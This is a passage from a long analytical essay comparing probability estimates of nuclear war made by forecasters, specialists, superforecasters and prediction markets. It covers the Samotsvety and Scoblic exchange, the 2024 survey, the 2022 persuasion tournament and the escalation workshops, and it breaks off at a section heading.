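In the comments, Misha Yagudin and Sempere answered that ignorance doesn't have to mean 50%. A nuclear war might consist of a single accident, stay in Ukraine, stay in Europe or spread to cities such as London. They argued that someone with no idea which would happen should start by giving each outcome 25%, then lower the last because a strike on London would probably lead to one on Moscow. Scoblic replied that the list is arbitrary. Splitting "stays in Ukraine" into one battlefield, one region and the whole country would make a strike on London look less likely just by lengthening the list. The choice of trials in Laplace's rule is arbitrary in the same way.

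The Metaculus forecasts are some evidence for Scoblic's side. Samotsvety's 0.067% a month adds up to about 0.6% over the nine months that the Metaculus forecasters considered. If both groups were right, more than half of all exchanges between Russia and NATO would become full-scale. But the groups were made up of different people, and the Metaculus forecasters might have put the chance of an exchange higher than Samotsvety did.

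Much of the disagreement over evacuation arose because Scoblic and Samotsvety read the question differently. Scoblic pictured people trying to leave London after a nuclear war had begun on the continent, with millions of others on the roads. Samotsvety's forecasters were thinking of readers who had decided in advance which events would make them leave and would go much earlier. Scoblic agreed that such people would have a better chance, though he doubted how many would keep to the plan or stay away for months. Using Samotsvety's 25% for this step would cut his total from 370 to about 130 in a million. The most pessimistic of Samotsvety's eight forecasters had put the risk at 112 in a million.

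Scoblic agreed to 78% only after he learned that the question covered larger attacks. He had first taken it to be about a single tactical weapon, which he thought would kill about 8% of people in central London.

Yagudin and Sempere traced part of the remaining gap to Rodriguez's use of an ordinary average, and Scoblic agreed that 0.13% would lower his estimate a bit. The correction matters less than they suggested, because Scoblic got his 0.10% a month by multiplying 5% by 25%, not from Rodriguez. Dropping the highest and lowest of its eight forecasts changed Samotsvety's own estimate by a factor of eight, more than any single step in the dispute with Scoblic. The geometric mean was 24 in a million without those two forecasts and 3.1 in a million with them, because the most optimistic forecaster had put the risk at 0.0001 in a million.

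Another commenter called an annual risk of 0.1% absurd, given how many false alarms there have been. Someone replied by applying Laplace's rule to a list of 16 close calls, which gave a 24% chance of a close call each year and a 5.8% chance that a close call leads to a detonation. Multiplied together, these give 1.4% a year, but the number of close calls cancels out, as the number of events does in Hellman's chain, so the result is again 1/71.

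The fifteenfold difference didn't lead to different decisions. For someone with fifty years left to live, a 24-in-a-million risk of death means an expected loss of about ten hours of life, and Samotsvety did not recommend leaving. Scoblic's figure means a loss of almost a week, yet he stayed in his home a few blocks from the White House. He expected conventional fighting to give warning, although his estimate of the odds of nuclear war would have risen sharply once that fighting began. The Carnegie Endowment hopes that forecasting will help analysts find out why they disagree about escalation. This exchange did that within a few weeks, but it didn't settle the main disagreement.

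### Forecasts of Russian use in autumn 2022

By early October 2022 Russia was losing ground in Ukraine, and Putin had promised to defend the territory he had just annexed. Samotsvety (2022) put the chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon in Ukraine at 5.3% within a month and 16% within a year. The post also lists Metaculus's figures at the time. The last column of the table gives the average monthly probability because the forecasts cover different periods.

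| Forecaster | Event | Deadline | Forecast | Average per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Samotsvety | Russia uses a nuclear weapon in Ukraine | One month | 5.3% | 5.3% |
| Metaculus | Nuclear detonation in Ukraine | End of 2022 | 7% | 2.4% |
| Samotsvety | Russia uses a nuclear weapon in Ukraine | One year | 16% | 1.5% |
| Metaculus | Death from a non-test detonation anywhere | End of 2023 | 12% | 0.9% |

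Samotsvety's 16% over a year is compatible with Metaculus's 7% by the end of 2022. Samotsvety's forecasters expected about a third of the year's risk to fall in the first month. If the rest was spread evenly over the other eleven months, their forecast also implies a chance of about 7% by the end of 2022. A former senior US official had separately told Sempere that he put the chance of nuclear use at 20%. Sempere first thought this too high and later regretted not giving it more weight.

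The wording of questions also mattered. Metaculus forecast a 12% chance of a death from a nuclear detonation before 2024, but 7% on a second question that counted only deliberate detonations. Together, these forecasts would imply a 5% chance that the only deaths came from an accidental or unauthorised detonation, which is hard to believe.

The group averages don't show how widely the forecasters disagreed. The seven Samotsvety forecasters' answers for the year ran from 0.5% to 42%. Asked how likely London was to be hit within a month if the nuclear conflict spread to NATO, they gave answers from 0.2% to 99.85%. Scoblic's March estimate of 65% was well inside that range, so the forecasters disagreed with each other about the old question of whether escalation can be controlled as much as they disagreed with him.

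The team put the chance that nuclear use in Ukraine would spread beyond it within a year at 9.6%, which makes the combined chance of both about 1.6%. If Russia did not use a nuclear weapon in Ukraine, they put the chance of a nuclear conflict elsewhere at only 0.13%. Nearly all the danger to NATO, in their view, ran through Ukraine. Their total was also above the 1.25% a year that Scoblic had given in March, when they were the optimists. (The October post misquotes him as having given 5% a month to a nuclear exchange. That was his figure for a conventional war within a year.)

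Breaking a question into steps did not make the answers consistent. Multiplying the team's three monthly steps gives 0.019% for a strike on London, but when Sempere asked for the probability directly, the answer was 0.066%. The direct answer should have been lower, because it covered only October, while each step allowed up to a month. Sempere considers a threefold difference fairly normal for events below 1%, and trusted the multiplied figure more.

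Two weeks after publishing its figures, the team thought they looked out of date and pointed readers to newer forecasts from the Swift Centre, a British non-profit that employs professional forecasters.

### What a track record can show

Samotsvety's forecasters won the first two seasons of CSET-Foretell, a forecasting contest run by a research centre at Georgetown University. This suggests that they start from sensible base rates, revise their forecasts as news arrives and are not overconfident, but it is weak evidence that they can tell a risk of 0.1% from one of 1%.

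If one forecaster gives 1% to each of a series of events, another gives 0.1%, and none of the events happens, it takes about 300 cases to reject the higher forecast by the rule of three. The cases must be independent, so 300 questions about the same war don't count as 300 tests. If a serious nuclear crisis comes about ten times in 81 years, as in the earlier example, 300 crises would take more than 2,400 years.

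Ordinary scoring also barely distinguishes a forecast of 1% from one of 0.1%. If the event does not happen, the Brier score is 0.0001 for the first and 0.000001 for the second. Moving from 50% to 51% on a single ordinary question changes the score by about a hundred times that difference. A forecaster could therefore be wrong by a factor of ten about every rare event and still win a tournament.

Metaculus had 865 resolved questions when it published its 2022 forecasts, but only three were about nuclear threats and 20 about armed conflict. On seven of the project's eight questions, forecasters could not enter a probability below 1%, so a forecaster who believed the probability was 0.1% had to enter at least 1%.

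Later nuclear questions add little evidence about forecasters' accuracy, because a final forecast is easy when a detonation has almost no time left to occur. Metaculus' *Will a non-test nuclear detonation cause at least 1 fatality before 2024?* closed at 0.4%, but had stood at 12% in October 2022. Metaculus' *Will there be at least 1 fatality from a non-test nuclear detonation* (2023), about the period before 2025, closed at 0.3%. Good Judgment Open's *Before 1 September 2025, will Russia or Belarus detonate a nuclear device* closed at 1%. None of the events happened.

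One Samotsvety forecaster put the probability of Russian nuclear use in the year after October 2022 at 42%, and another put it at 0.5%. No such use occurred, but this is weak evidence that the second forecaster was more accurate, because the first had still implied a 58% chance of that outcome and the second a 99.5% chance. The outcome therefore favours the lower forecast by a factor of only 1.7, although the two forecasts differed by a factor of 84.

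A better test would use hundreds of unrelated rare events, such as coups, dam failures and the sudden deaths of leaders. If a forecaster gave 300 such events a 1% chance each and about three happened, that would be evidence that the forecaster's 1% estimates were reliable. But this skill might not carry over to nuclear war. According to one Samotsvety member, superforecasters who reviewed their forecasts of Russia's invasion of Ukraine found that they had relied too heavily on certain base rates and underestimated Putin's willingness to take big risks. These errors would matter even more for nuclear use, which might depend on a single person's decision.

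Another member cited a rule of thumb from the forecasting site Good Judgment Open that forecasters should never go below 5% if an event depends on one person's decision, because outsiders can't see that person's reasons. The rule makes sense in an acute crisis but can't hold in general, because the record since 1945 is strong evidence against a 5% annual risk from even one leader.

Forecasters with good track records also disagree about conventional war. In May 2025, the Swift Centre's forecasters estimated for UnHerd the chance that a clash between India and Pakistan would cause at least 100 uniformed casualties by the middle of the month. Their average was 8.5%, but individual estimates ranged from 2% to 28%, even though the deadline was days away and the two countries had fought several times before.

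Forecasters have also doubted that their platforms would give much warning. In *If there's a fatality from an offensive nuclear detonation by 2024* (2021), Metaculus asked whether the site's own forecast would rise above 20% for a day during the week before such a detonation. The 87 people who answered gave it a 50% chance. Metaculus annulled the question because no detonation occurred.

### Crowds and markets in 2025 and 2026

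Recent Metaculus forecasts depend heavily on the question asked. In November 2025, *Will no non-test nuclear weapons be detonated before 2035?* (randallburns, 2019) was at 75%, implying a 25% chance of a non-test detonation, or about 3.1% a year. At the same time, the site's forecast for a detonation as an act of war by 2050 was also 25%, or 1.2% a year. About a year earlier, Metaculus' *Will a nuclear weapon be detonated as an act of war* was at 20%.

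The 25% forecasts for 2035 and 2050 are hard to reconcile. The 2035 question also counts accidents and terrorism, but forecasters on the site gave only a 1% chance to a fatal attack by a non-state group by 2030. Taken at face value, the forecasts imply almost no risk of nuclear use in war between 2035 and 2050. The mismatch more likely arises because 176 people answered one question and 501 the other.

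Metaculus' *How many nuclear weapons will be detonated offensively by 2050?* (2021) makes the inconsistency worse. Forecasters assign probabilities to different numbers of weapons, and in 2025 they gave zero a 46% chance. That implies a 54% chance of at least one, more than twice the 25% on the yes-or-no question for the same period. The site's forecast for a global thermonuclear war by 2070 was 11%, or about 0.26% a year.

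Questions about shorter periods can produce much higher figures because they count nuclear tests. Good Judgment Open's *Before 1 January 2027, will a nuclear device be detonated* (2025) stood at 29% in about December 2025, shortly after news reports that the United States was set to resume nuclear testing. Anyone can take part in Good Judgment Open, so this is not a superforecasters' estimate. In March 2026, according to The Block's *Polymarket removes nuclear detonation market after backlash* (2026), the betting site Polymarket announced a 22% chance of a detonation during the year. Struct's *Nuclear weapon detonation by December 31* gives the rules of a Polymarket contract on this question, which would have paid out for a test or an accident anywhere on Earth or in space. By contrast, Manifold's *Nuclear weapon used offensively in 2026*, a play-money market that excludes tests and accidents,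 stood at 2%. Polymarket's figure therefore mostly reflected the risk of a nuclear test rather than nuclear war.

Polymarket soon took its market down. 404 Media's *Polymarket Pulls Bet on Nuclear Detonation in 2026* reports that traders had bet close to a million dollars within hours, and that Polymarket archived the page instead of just closing the bet, which removed the record. Critics feared that people with secret information would profit. A few days earlier, newly created accounts had earned about $1 million on the timing of American strikes on Iran. *Why did Polymarket trading surge an hour before the Iran war started?* (Overton, 2026) investigates the pattern. Insiders' bets can make a price more accurate shortly before an attack, but they also let officials profit from a war they help to start, and an unexplained jump in the price could alarm the other side in a crisis. Tarek Mansour,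 who runs the rival site Kalshi, said that regulated American markets are not allowed to offer bets on war.

Market prices can also be inaccurate for small probabilities, even when nobody cheats. Suppose the true chance of nuclear use in a year is 0.3% but the price implies 2%. A trader who thinks the price is too high can pay 98 cents for a contract that returns a dollar if no nuclear weapon is used. That earns about 2% over the year, less than a savings account paying 4%, unless the site pays interest on deposits. Few people will bother to correct the price, so a market at 2% is weak evidence against a true risk of 0.3%.

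The opposite error arises because a nuclear war could prevent winning traders from collecting. If the chance of a war is 2%, but in half of the cases the trader would be dead or the site unable to pay, a contract that promises a dollar if war occurs is worth only about one cent. This matters little for a single weapon used on a distant battlefield, where most traders would still collect, but much more for a full-scale war. It also affects unpaid forecasters, who can give a global nuclear war a probability of zero without worrying about their ranking afterwards.

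## Specialists and superforecasters given the same question

Comparisons between specialists and forecasters usually rely on answers to different questions, so it is hard to tell how much of the gap comes from the people and how much from the questions. In the 2024 survey on nuclear catastrophe and a 2022 forecasting tournament, both groups answered the same questions. The specialists' median was higher in both, and the answers to dozens of follow-up questions give some idea of why.

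### The 2024 survey

Williams and colleagues ran the survey for the Forecasting Research Institute and the Open Nuclear Network, a group of analysts who work on nuclear risk. They first interviewed 14 experienced specialists to find out which future events would change people's minds about the danger. To recruit more, they advertised through professional networks, searched the staff pages of research organisations, and asked people to suggest two colleagues who would largely agree with them and two who would largely disagree. They emailed 514 specialists directly. Of the specialists, 239 registered, 171 had enough experience, and 110 completed the main questionnaire between March and May 2024. Of the 55 superforecasters who showed interest, 41 completed it.

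Another 401 members of the American public answered a shorter version. They had joined earlier studies by the institute after seeing Facebook advertisements aimed at people interested in world news, so they were not a random sample of Americans.

For the main question, participants estimated the probability that "by 2045, one or more incidents involving nuclear weapons" would kill more than 10 million people within five years. They explained their answers in writing and could win prizes for good explanations and for accuracy on questions with earlier deadlines. The median specialist spent about 7.5 hours on this questionnaire and a second one about policy, and the median superforecaster spent about 13.

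| Group | Respondents | Median | Middle half of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialists | 110 | 5% | 1% to 18.5% |
| Superforecasters | 41 | 1% | 0.15% to 2.3% |
| American public | 401 | 10% | 1% to 35% |

The specialists differed from one another more than their median differed from the superforecasters' median. The top of the specialists' middle half was 18.5 times the bottom, while the two medians differed by a factor of five. In annual terms, the specialists' middle half runs from about 0.05% to 1%, which is nearly the whole range of published estimates from every method. The superforecasters were almost as divided in relative terms, with a factor of 15 between the top and bottom of their middle half, but their estimates were lower. Three-quarters of them answered 2.3% or less, which is less than half the specialists' median.

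The specialists were a more international group than those in earlier surveys, with 28 born in the United States, 17 in Pakistan and nine in India. But only five were born in Russia and one in China, partly because the questionnaire was only in English. Few worked in government or the armed forces.

### Opinions, experience and employers

There is little evidence in the data that specialists and superforecasters gave different estimates because they hold different opinions about nuclear weapons. Asked which of three statements about deterrence came closest to their own view, 33% of specialists and 24% of superforecasters chose the one that calls deterrence inherently fragile. 56% of specialists and 44% of superforecasters thought that any deliberate use of a nuclear weapon was highly likely to lead to an exchange of several. Neither difference is statistically significant.

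The differences are also too small to produce a fivefold gap. Nine percentage points of 110 specialists is about ten people. Even if the ten highest answers had instead been the ten lowest, the median would have moved only from about the 55th-lowest answer to the 45th, and the answers do not fall to 1% until about the 28th.

Specialists who thought deterrence fragile or escalation very likely gave higher estimates than their colleagues, but the difference could be due to chance, and superforecasters with these views gave lower estimates than other superforecasters. In Tetlock's 1997 panel, the correlation between doubts about deterrence and the estimated risk of nuclear war reached 0.77. The 2024 survey measured opinion crudely, by a choice between three statements, and a survey that splits 110 people into three camps can easily miss a moderate effect. Opinions about deterrence may therefore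 still matter, even though they explain little of the difference between specialists and superforecasters.

Age and years of experience made no significant difference to the specialists' estimates either. If working in the field gradually made people more worried, veterans should give higher estimates than newcomers. They did not, although they were more sceptical that policies would help. Worried people may still be more likely to enter the field. Specialists with government jobs tended to give lower estimates and those at advocacy organisations higher ones, as one would expect if people join the profession for opposite reasons, but the groups were too small to rule out chance.

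Specialists might also exaggerate the danger of the particular conflict they study. To test this, Williams and colleagues asked everyone how likely each rivalry was to be the cause if a catastrophe happened. The 15 specialists who had chosen to answer questions on Korea gave it a median of 28%, compared with 20% from the other specialists. That was the only significant difference. Those who chose India and Pakistan gave that rivalry 15%, the same as everyone else.

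### Triggers and what follows them

Questions about particular events before 2030 provide a better clue. Participants estimated the probability of each event, then the probability of a catastrophe by 2045 if it happened and if it did not. Each multiplier is a person's estimate of the probability of catastrophe if the event happened, divided by their original estimate. A multiplier of 3 means that the event would triple that person's estimate. Conflicts between named countries had to kill more than 500 people within a calendar year to count, but a Chinese invasion of Taiwan would count whatever its death toll.

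| Event before 2030 | Probability, specialists | Probability, superforecasters | Multiplier, specialists | Multiplier, superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conflict between Russia and the US | 5% | 1.8% | 3.1 | 2.8 |
| Conflict between Russia and another NATO member | 10% | 5.5% | 3.0 | 1.9 |
| Chinese invasion of Taiwan | 25% | 19% | 2.3 | 1.9 |
| Conflict between India and Pakistan | 20% | 6.5% | 1.4 | 1.0 |
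| Iran acquires nuclear weapons | 25% | 30% | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| Deliberate detonation, other than a test | 1% | 0.5% | 4.1 | 6.7 |
| Launch on a false belief of being under attack | 1.3% | 0.1% | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Accidental detonation | 1% | 0.05% | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The specialists thought most of these triggers more likely than the superforecasters did, but the two groups mostly agreed about how much each one would raise the risk. Their dispute is not only about how often crises start, because they would still differ about fivefold after a conflict between Russia and the United States had begun. Such a conflict would raise the specialists' estimate from 5% to about 15%, and the superforecasters' from 1% to about 3%.

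If the superforecasters accepted the specialists' 5% chance of such a conflict but changed nothing else, their estimate of a catastrophe by 2045 would rise only from 1% to 1.06%, because they think even a war between Russia and the United States would probably kill far fewer than 10 million people. If the conflict happened, the specialists' estimate would rise by about 11 percentage points and the superforecasters' by about 2. Scoblic and Samotsvety disagreed in much the same way over London. They nearly agreed on the chance of a nuclear exchange but differed over how far it would spread.

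The two groups' estimates are closer together if someone has already detonated a nuclear weapon on purpose. The specialists' estimate then rises to about 20% and the superforecasters' to about 7%, a threefold gap. Part of the disagreement is therefore about the steps from fighting to first use, and a larger part is about what happens after the first detonation. Yet the two groups gave similar answers when they chose between verbal descriptions of escalation. People who agree that escalation to several weapons is "highly likely" can still give very different probabilities of 10 million deaths.

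These products are only illustrative, because multiplying a group's medians does not give the median of its members' products. The multipliers for a conflict between Russia and the United States come from 50 of the specialists and 36 of the superforecasters, while the 5% and the 1% come from everyone in each group. A specialist's starting estimate also limits the multiplier, since tripling 50% would exceed 100%, whereas 0.1% can be multiplied by a hundred.

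The medians can be misleading about when the risk falls. A catastrophe before 2030 would have to begin with a deliberate, mistaken or accidental detonation before 2030. Multiplying the specialists' median probability of each kind by the chance that it leads to catastrophe, and adding the three results, gives about 0.45%. The specialists put the probability of a catastrophe by 2045 at 5%, so the other 4.5 points would have to fall between 2030 and 2045, making the annual risk about four times as high after 2030 as before. The same calculation for the superforecasters gives a tenfold rise. Some participants may expect the danger to grow, but few people can have meant a jump that large. More likely, the people who gave high probabilities to a detonation also gave high probabilities to a catastrophe, and the medians don't reflect that link. A quarter of the specialists put the probability of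 a deliberate detonation before 2030 at 10% or more.

### Unusual events, good and bad

The specialists also gave higher probabilities to many hopeful events. They put the chance of a new arms control agreement between Russia and the United States or NATO by 2030 at 20%, while the superforecasters put it at 10%. The specialists gave a 15% chance to an American return to the Iran nuclear deal or a similar one, and the superforecasters gave it 9%. Among these events, the gap was widest for a promise by all eight states that openly have nuclear weapons to keep humans in control of launches, which the specialists thought 37.5% likely and the superforecasters 6%.

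The difference disappears or reverses for events that happen regularly. The superforecasters put the chance of a formal summit between the American and Chinese leaders by 2030 at 78%, and the specialists put it at 70%.

Pessimism alone therefore can't explain why the specialists gave a higher probability of catastrophe. They seem to expect more change of every kind, while the superforecasters lean towards things staying as they are. Expecting little change works well on most tournament questions, because most of the dramatic events they ask about don't happen before the deadline. It may be less reliable over two decades, when the status quo has more time to break down. The specialists may also know of openings for diplomacy that outsiders miss, or may find it easier to imagine change in a field they know in detail. There are exceptions, including Iran acquiring nuclear weapons, which the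 superforecasters thought slightly more likely.

The second questionnaire, which 109 specialists and 39 superforecasters completed, asked how much particular policies would reduce the risk. Both groups gave first place to a secure network through which the leaders of all nuclear-armed states could talk in a crisis. The median specialist thought it would cut the risk of catastrophe by 25% and the median superforecaster by 15%. "Failsafe reviews", in which each government looks for ways its own systems could cause a mistaken or accidental launch, came second. The median specialist thought six policies together would halve the risk, and the median superforecaster thought they would cut it by 42%.

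Alexander Sorg presented these findings at a Belfer Center seminar in October 2025, in an article that proposes using forecasting to complement formal models, wargames and ordinary surveys. The article stresses that participants saw less value in two often-discussed measures, a promise not to use nuclear weapons first and an end to the US president's sole authority to order a launch.

The shared ranking is useful whichever group is right about the level of risk, but the size of the benefit depends on which group is right. The median specialist expected the six policies to remove 2 percentage points of risk by 2045, while the median superforecaster expected 0.3. A government comparing nuclear risk with other dangers would reach very different conclusions about how much to spend depending on which estimate it used. Williams and colleagues advise against using their figures to work out value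 for money, partly because much of the benefit might come from preventing wars far deadlier than their threshold.

### How people reached their numbers

Participants in the two main groups wrote about 747,000 words explaining their estimates. Those who put the probability below 1% and those who put it above 10% were mostly looking at the same facts. The low forecasters tended to say that deterrence has held since 1945 and that killing 10 million people would take many weapons aimed at large cities. The high forecasters pointed to the collapse of arms control treaties, rivalries between nuclear powers and the growing use of nuclear threats.

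Participants' reasoning from facts to numbers was often weak. One participant reckoned that the world has about one close call a year, counting unknown ones, assumed that one would lead to a catastrophe about every twenty years, and wrote down 5%. But one catastrophe in twenty years is 5% a year, or a cumulative probability of about 66% by 2045. Another assigned 50% to the collapse of arms control agreements, 10% to the existence of stockpiles, 5% to the lack of dialogue and up to 10% to misinformation and similar influences. These figures describe how many ways of avoiding nuclear war the participant thought had closed, not the chance of war.

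A third participant arrived at about 3%. Half of that came from multiplying 38 future leaders of nuclear states by a 4% chance of depression and a 1% chance of a suicidal breakdown, as if every such breakdown would end in catastrophe. Another participant first answered 0.1%, then raised it to 0.46% after learning that this is the chance of rolling three sixes in a row, which seemed "not outside the realm of possibility".

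The published explanations do not identify which group each writer belonged to, but there is other evidence that the superforecasters handled probabilities more consistently. Williams and colleagues looked for incoherent answers, such as a probability of catastrophe that fell both if an event happened and if it did not. They discarded all of a person's conditional forecasts when three or more were faulty, which affected 19 of the 110 specialists (17%) and two of the 41 superforecasters (5%). Those 19 specialists still count towards the median of 5%. The errors are a reason to trust the specialists' exact figures less, but they do not show that the figures are too high, because poor arithmetic can push an estimate in either direction.

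### Predicting other people's forecasts

Nobody can score a forecast about 2045 for nearly two decades, so Williams and colleagues used reciprocal scoring, in which participants predict other people's answers and are scored on how close they come. Every participant predicted the specialists' median for a nuclear catastrophe by 2045 and for five of the events before 2030. The method assumes that the best way to guess a careful group's answer is often to work out the right answer oneself. According to Williams and colleagues, it can produce forecasts as accurate as those of people whose reward depends on what actually happens.

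The superforecasters guessed the specialists' median estimate for a catastrophe more accurately than the specialists did, so they probably knew what specialists think and gave low estimates for some other reason. The specialists were better at guessing their colleagues' median answers about events before 2030, perhaps because they often discuss such events with each other and rarely discuss the probability of 10 million deaths.

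Williams and colleagues then sorted the specialists by how well they had guessed their fellow specialists' median estimate of the probability of a catastrophe. The best third of guessers gave a median of 2% for their own estimates, the middle third 0.5%, and the worst third 25%. Without the worst third, the specialists' median would be between 0.5% and 2%, close to the superforecasters' 1%. The specialists' higher figure could come from a minority who are out of touch with their own field.

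But sorting people this way removes high estimates almost automatically. People tend to assume that others think as they do, so a specialist who believes the risk is 25% will probably guess too high for colleagues as well. The actual median was also only 5%, so a guess could be at most 5 percentage points too low but up to 95 too high. If accuracy means distance in percentage points, the worst third will consist largely of people who guessed too high, whether or not their own estimates are sensible.

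On the questions about events before 2030, by contrast, specialists who were good at predicting their colleagues' answers tended to give higher probabilities of a catastrophe by 2045. Reciprocal scoring therefore favours the less worried specialists by one measure and the more worried ones by the other. It also rewards people for knowing what a group believes, even if the whole group is wrong.

### What the early questions can settle

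Some of the survey's questions can be answered long before 2045, including five numerical ones with deadlines in 2026. These cover the number of nuclear warheads in the world and in particular countries, deaths in 2025 in the war between Russia and Ukraine and in other conflicts involving nuclear states, and the number of countries that had signed the treaty banning nuclear weapons by January 2026. Accuracy on these questions can show who follows the subject closely, but it is weak evidence of who can judge a 1% risk.

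The yes-or-no questions about 2030 are more relevant. They can resolve as "yes" at any time but as "no" only at the deadline, so any early results will favour whoever gave the higher probabilities. As of December 2026, Iran has not joined the nuclear-armed states and China has not invaded Taiwan. If the risk of an invasion were constant, the specialists' forecast implied an 87% chance of no invasion by then and the superforecasters' forecast a 91% chance, so the lack of an invasion is only very weak evidence in favour of the superforecasters.

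The question on India and Pakistan requires more than 500 deaths in a calendar year, normally as counted by the Uppsala Conflict Data Program, a Swedish research project. Only 1999, the year of the Kargil war, passed that number between 1989 and 2020. One such year in 32 implies about a 17% chance before 2030, much closer to the specialists' 20% than to the superforecasters' 6.5%. The four days of fighting in May 2025 will count only if Uppsala's figure for the year exceeds 500.

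A nuclear test would be only modest evidence that the specialists forecast better than the superforecasters. The specialists gave a North Korean test before 2030 a 72.5% chance and the superforecasters gave it 60%, so a test would favour the specialists by a factor of only 1.2. A test by any other nuclear state would favour them by about two to one, because they gave it a 23.5% chance and the superforecasters gave it 12%.

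Even complete results in 2030 would do little to settle the disagreement. The survey covered seven armed conflicts, four of them in the table above. If the conflicts are independent, the chance that none of the seven happens is about 1.5 times as high under the superforecasters' medians as under the specialists'. The larger part of the disagreement is about how likely a war between nuclear powers is to kill 10 million people, and that outcome would not directly test this.

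### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022 to test whether discussion could narrow disagreements that early results can't settle. It brought together 89 superforecasters and 80 experts in various fields. Over four stages, participants made forecasts, joined teams, compared their reasoning and revised their answers. They earned rewards for accurate forecasts and for explanations that made other people's forecasts more accurate. Each team wrote a summary of its discussions.

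The table gives the final-stage medians for two outcomes: the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years, and human extinction, which here includes a fall in population below 5,000. The public sample, all college graduates, answered a separate survey and took no part in the discussions.

| Group | Tenth of humanity, by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 | Extinction, by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
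|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 88 superforecasters | 0.5% | 1.8% | 4% | 0.001% | 0.01% | 0.074% |
| 13 nuclear specialists | 1% | 3.4% | 8% | 0.02% | 0.12% | 0.55% |
| About 45 experts in other fields | 1.4% | 4% | 8% | 0.01% | 0.071% | 0.19% |
| About 15 general experts on extinction risks | 1% | 3.1% | 7.2% | 0.03% | 0.17% | 0.7% |
| 478 members of the public | 4% | 6% | 10% | 1% | 1% | 2% |

The nuclear specialists' median comes from only 13 people (12 by the count of Williams and colleagues), so on its own it could easily be a fluke. It is more credible because both groups of other experts gave about the same probabilities for the death of a tenth of humanity. This agreement also weakens the idea that the specialists gave higher estimates because they know more about nuclear weapons, since experts with no special knowledge of the subject reached the same 8% by 2100. The superforecasters'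 estimates may be the ones that need explaining, because they are lower than everyone else's, including the public's.

The disagreement grew with the severity of the outcome. The specialists gave a 4.5% chance that a single nuclear weapon would kill more than 1,000 people by 2030, and the superforecasters gave 4%, though only four specialists answered. The specialists' estimate was twice as high for the death of a tenth of humanity by 2100, and more than seven times as high for extinction. Dividing each group's extinction estimate by its estimate for the death of a tenth of humanity gives the chance that a war which kills a tenth of humanity goes on to cause extinction, which is about 7% for the specialists and 2% for the superforecasters.

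The Forecasting Research Institute suggests that the groups may have disagreed more about nuclear winter than about the chance of war. In a nuclear winter, soot from burning cities would block sunlight, cool the planet and ruin harvests. Some participants thought even a war between India and Pakistan could cause a catastrophic one, while others doubted that a global nuclear war would. Sceptics noted that much of the research comes from people who have campaigned for arms control, though one team added that researchers may have started campaigning because their results frightened them. Others argued that extinction would be very hard to cause in any case, since a war between great powers would mostly hit the Northern Hemisphere and some people live in remote places that nobody would target.

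The teams also disagreed about near misses. Participants with higher estimates gave more weight to the close calls of the Cold War and to the failings of the leaders involved. Some tried to count the incidents and give each a probability of ending in war, but one team concluded that any such adjustment would be "very subjective". Participants most often mentioned a scenario in which Russia uses a nuclear weapon after a defeat in Ukraine. That scenario may explain why the superforecasters gave a 4% probability to a nuclear weapon killing more than 1,000 people by 2030, but only about 3% to nuclear use against a nuclear-armed state or its treaty ally. Ukraine is neither, so an attack there would count only towards the first figure.

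The superforecasters' estimates in the 2022 tournament and the 2024 survey are inconsistent. In 2022 their median forecast that nuclear weapons would kill some 800 million people by 2050 implied an annual probability of about 0.06%. In 2024 a different group gave about 0.05% a year to 10 million deaths, although that event is at least as likely as the larger one, which it includes. Greater fear in October 2022, when Russia was threatening to use nuclear weapons, might explain this, but the specialists' annual figure rose from 0.12% for the larger event to 0.24% for the smaller. A simpler possibility is that people give about 1% over the whole forecast period to any outcome they think very unlikely, whether it means 10 million deaths or 800 million.

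The specialists' median was five times the superforecasters' in 2024, when people answered questionnaires, but only twice as high in the tournament, after months of debate. It is risky to conclude that discussion reduced the gap, because the events, years and participants all differed, and the final medians don't show how far apart the groups were when the tournament began. The groups still differed after the debate, though they disagreed less about nuclear weapons than about AI.

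The participants had four months to discuss the question, money at stake and a reason to change their minds when they heard a better argument. But much of their disagreement was about which base rate to use, how much weight to give each near miss and how reliable climate models are when nobody can test them without a nuclear war. Discussion could clarify these disagreements, but the evidence needed to settle them was missing.

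## Escalation workshops and the doubt whether numbers are worth giving

In the 2024 survey, specialists and superforecasters disagreed most about what would happen after nuclear powers started fighting. Kwong, Bartoux and Acton ran three workshops for the Carnegie Endowment that year to examine that stage. They described a crisis that had already killed people and asked how far it would escalate, rather than asking for the probability of nuclear war by a certain date.

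### A ladder with six thresholds

Each workshop lasted a day and covered the United States and one adversary: North Korea in Washington, Russia in London and China at Stanford. Twelve to fourteen people attended each one, 36 in all, including nuclear specialists, country specialists, forecasters with good track records, and a few psychologists and scientists.

Everyone considered four invented crises set in 2029, each beginning with 25 deaths. In one of the Korean crises, the United States prepares to station nuclear weapons in South Korea again. North Korea fires at allied aircraft during an exercise, and the allies destroy the missile battery, killing 12 soldiers. North Korea then launches missiles at the air base that would house the weapons, killing eight South Koreans and five Americans.

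Participants estimated the probability that a crisis that had reached one threshold would go on to the next. They could also add probabilities for jumps over thresholds, such as from the first deaths straight to a nuclear strike on an American state. They discussed how escalation might happen and could revise their answers, but the organisers asked them to keep their figures private so that nobody would anchor on someone else's. The table lists the thresholds after the initial crisis and shows how likely a crisis is to reach each one if every step has the same probability and there are no jumps.

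| Threshold | 50% per step | 10% per step | 1% per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Another 100 people die | 1 in 2 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 100 |
| 2. The adversary puts its nuclear forces on alert | 1 in 4 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 3. The adversary uses a nuclear weapon in the region | 1 in 8 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1 million |
| 4. The United States uses a nuclear weapon | 1 in 16 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 million |
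| 5. The adversary uses a nuclear weapon against a US state | 1 in 32 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10 billion |

If one person gives each step a 10% chance and another gives each step 1%, they differ by a factor of ten on each step but by a factor of 100,000 on the chance of all-out war, which here means threshold 5. If they differed by a factor of ten on every step but in a random direction each time, the differences would partly cancel, and their estimates of all-out war would typically differ by a factor of about 170. People who are generally pessimistic tend to give high answers at every step, so their differences from optimists compound almost in full.

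The number of steps matters too. A person who says 10% whenever escalation seems unlikely will give all-out war a chance of 1 in 100,000 on this five-step ladder, but 1 in 1,000 on a ladder with three steps. In his dispute with Samotsvety over London, Scoblic had similarly objected that a longer list of ways to contain a war makes containment look more likely.

### Twenty orders of magnitude

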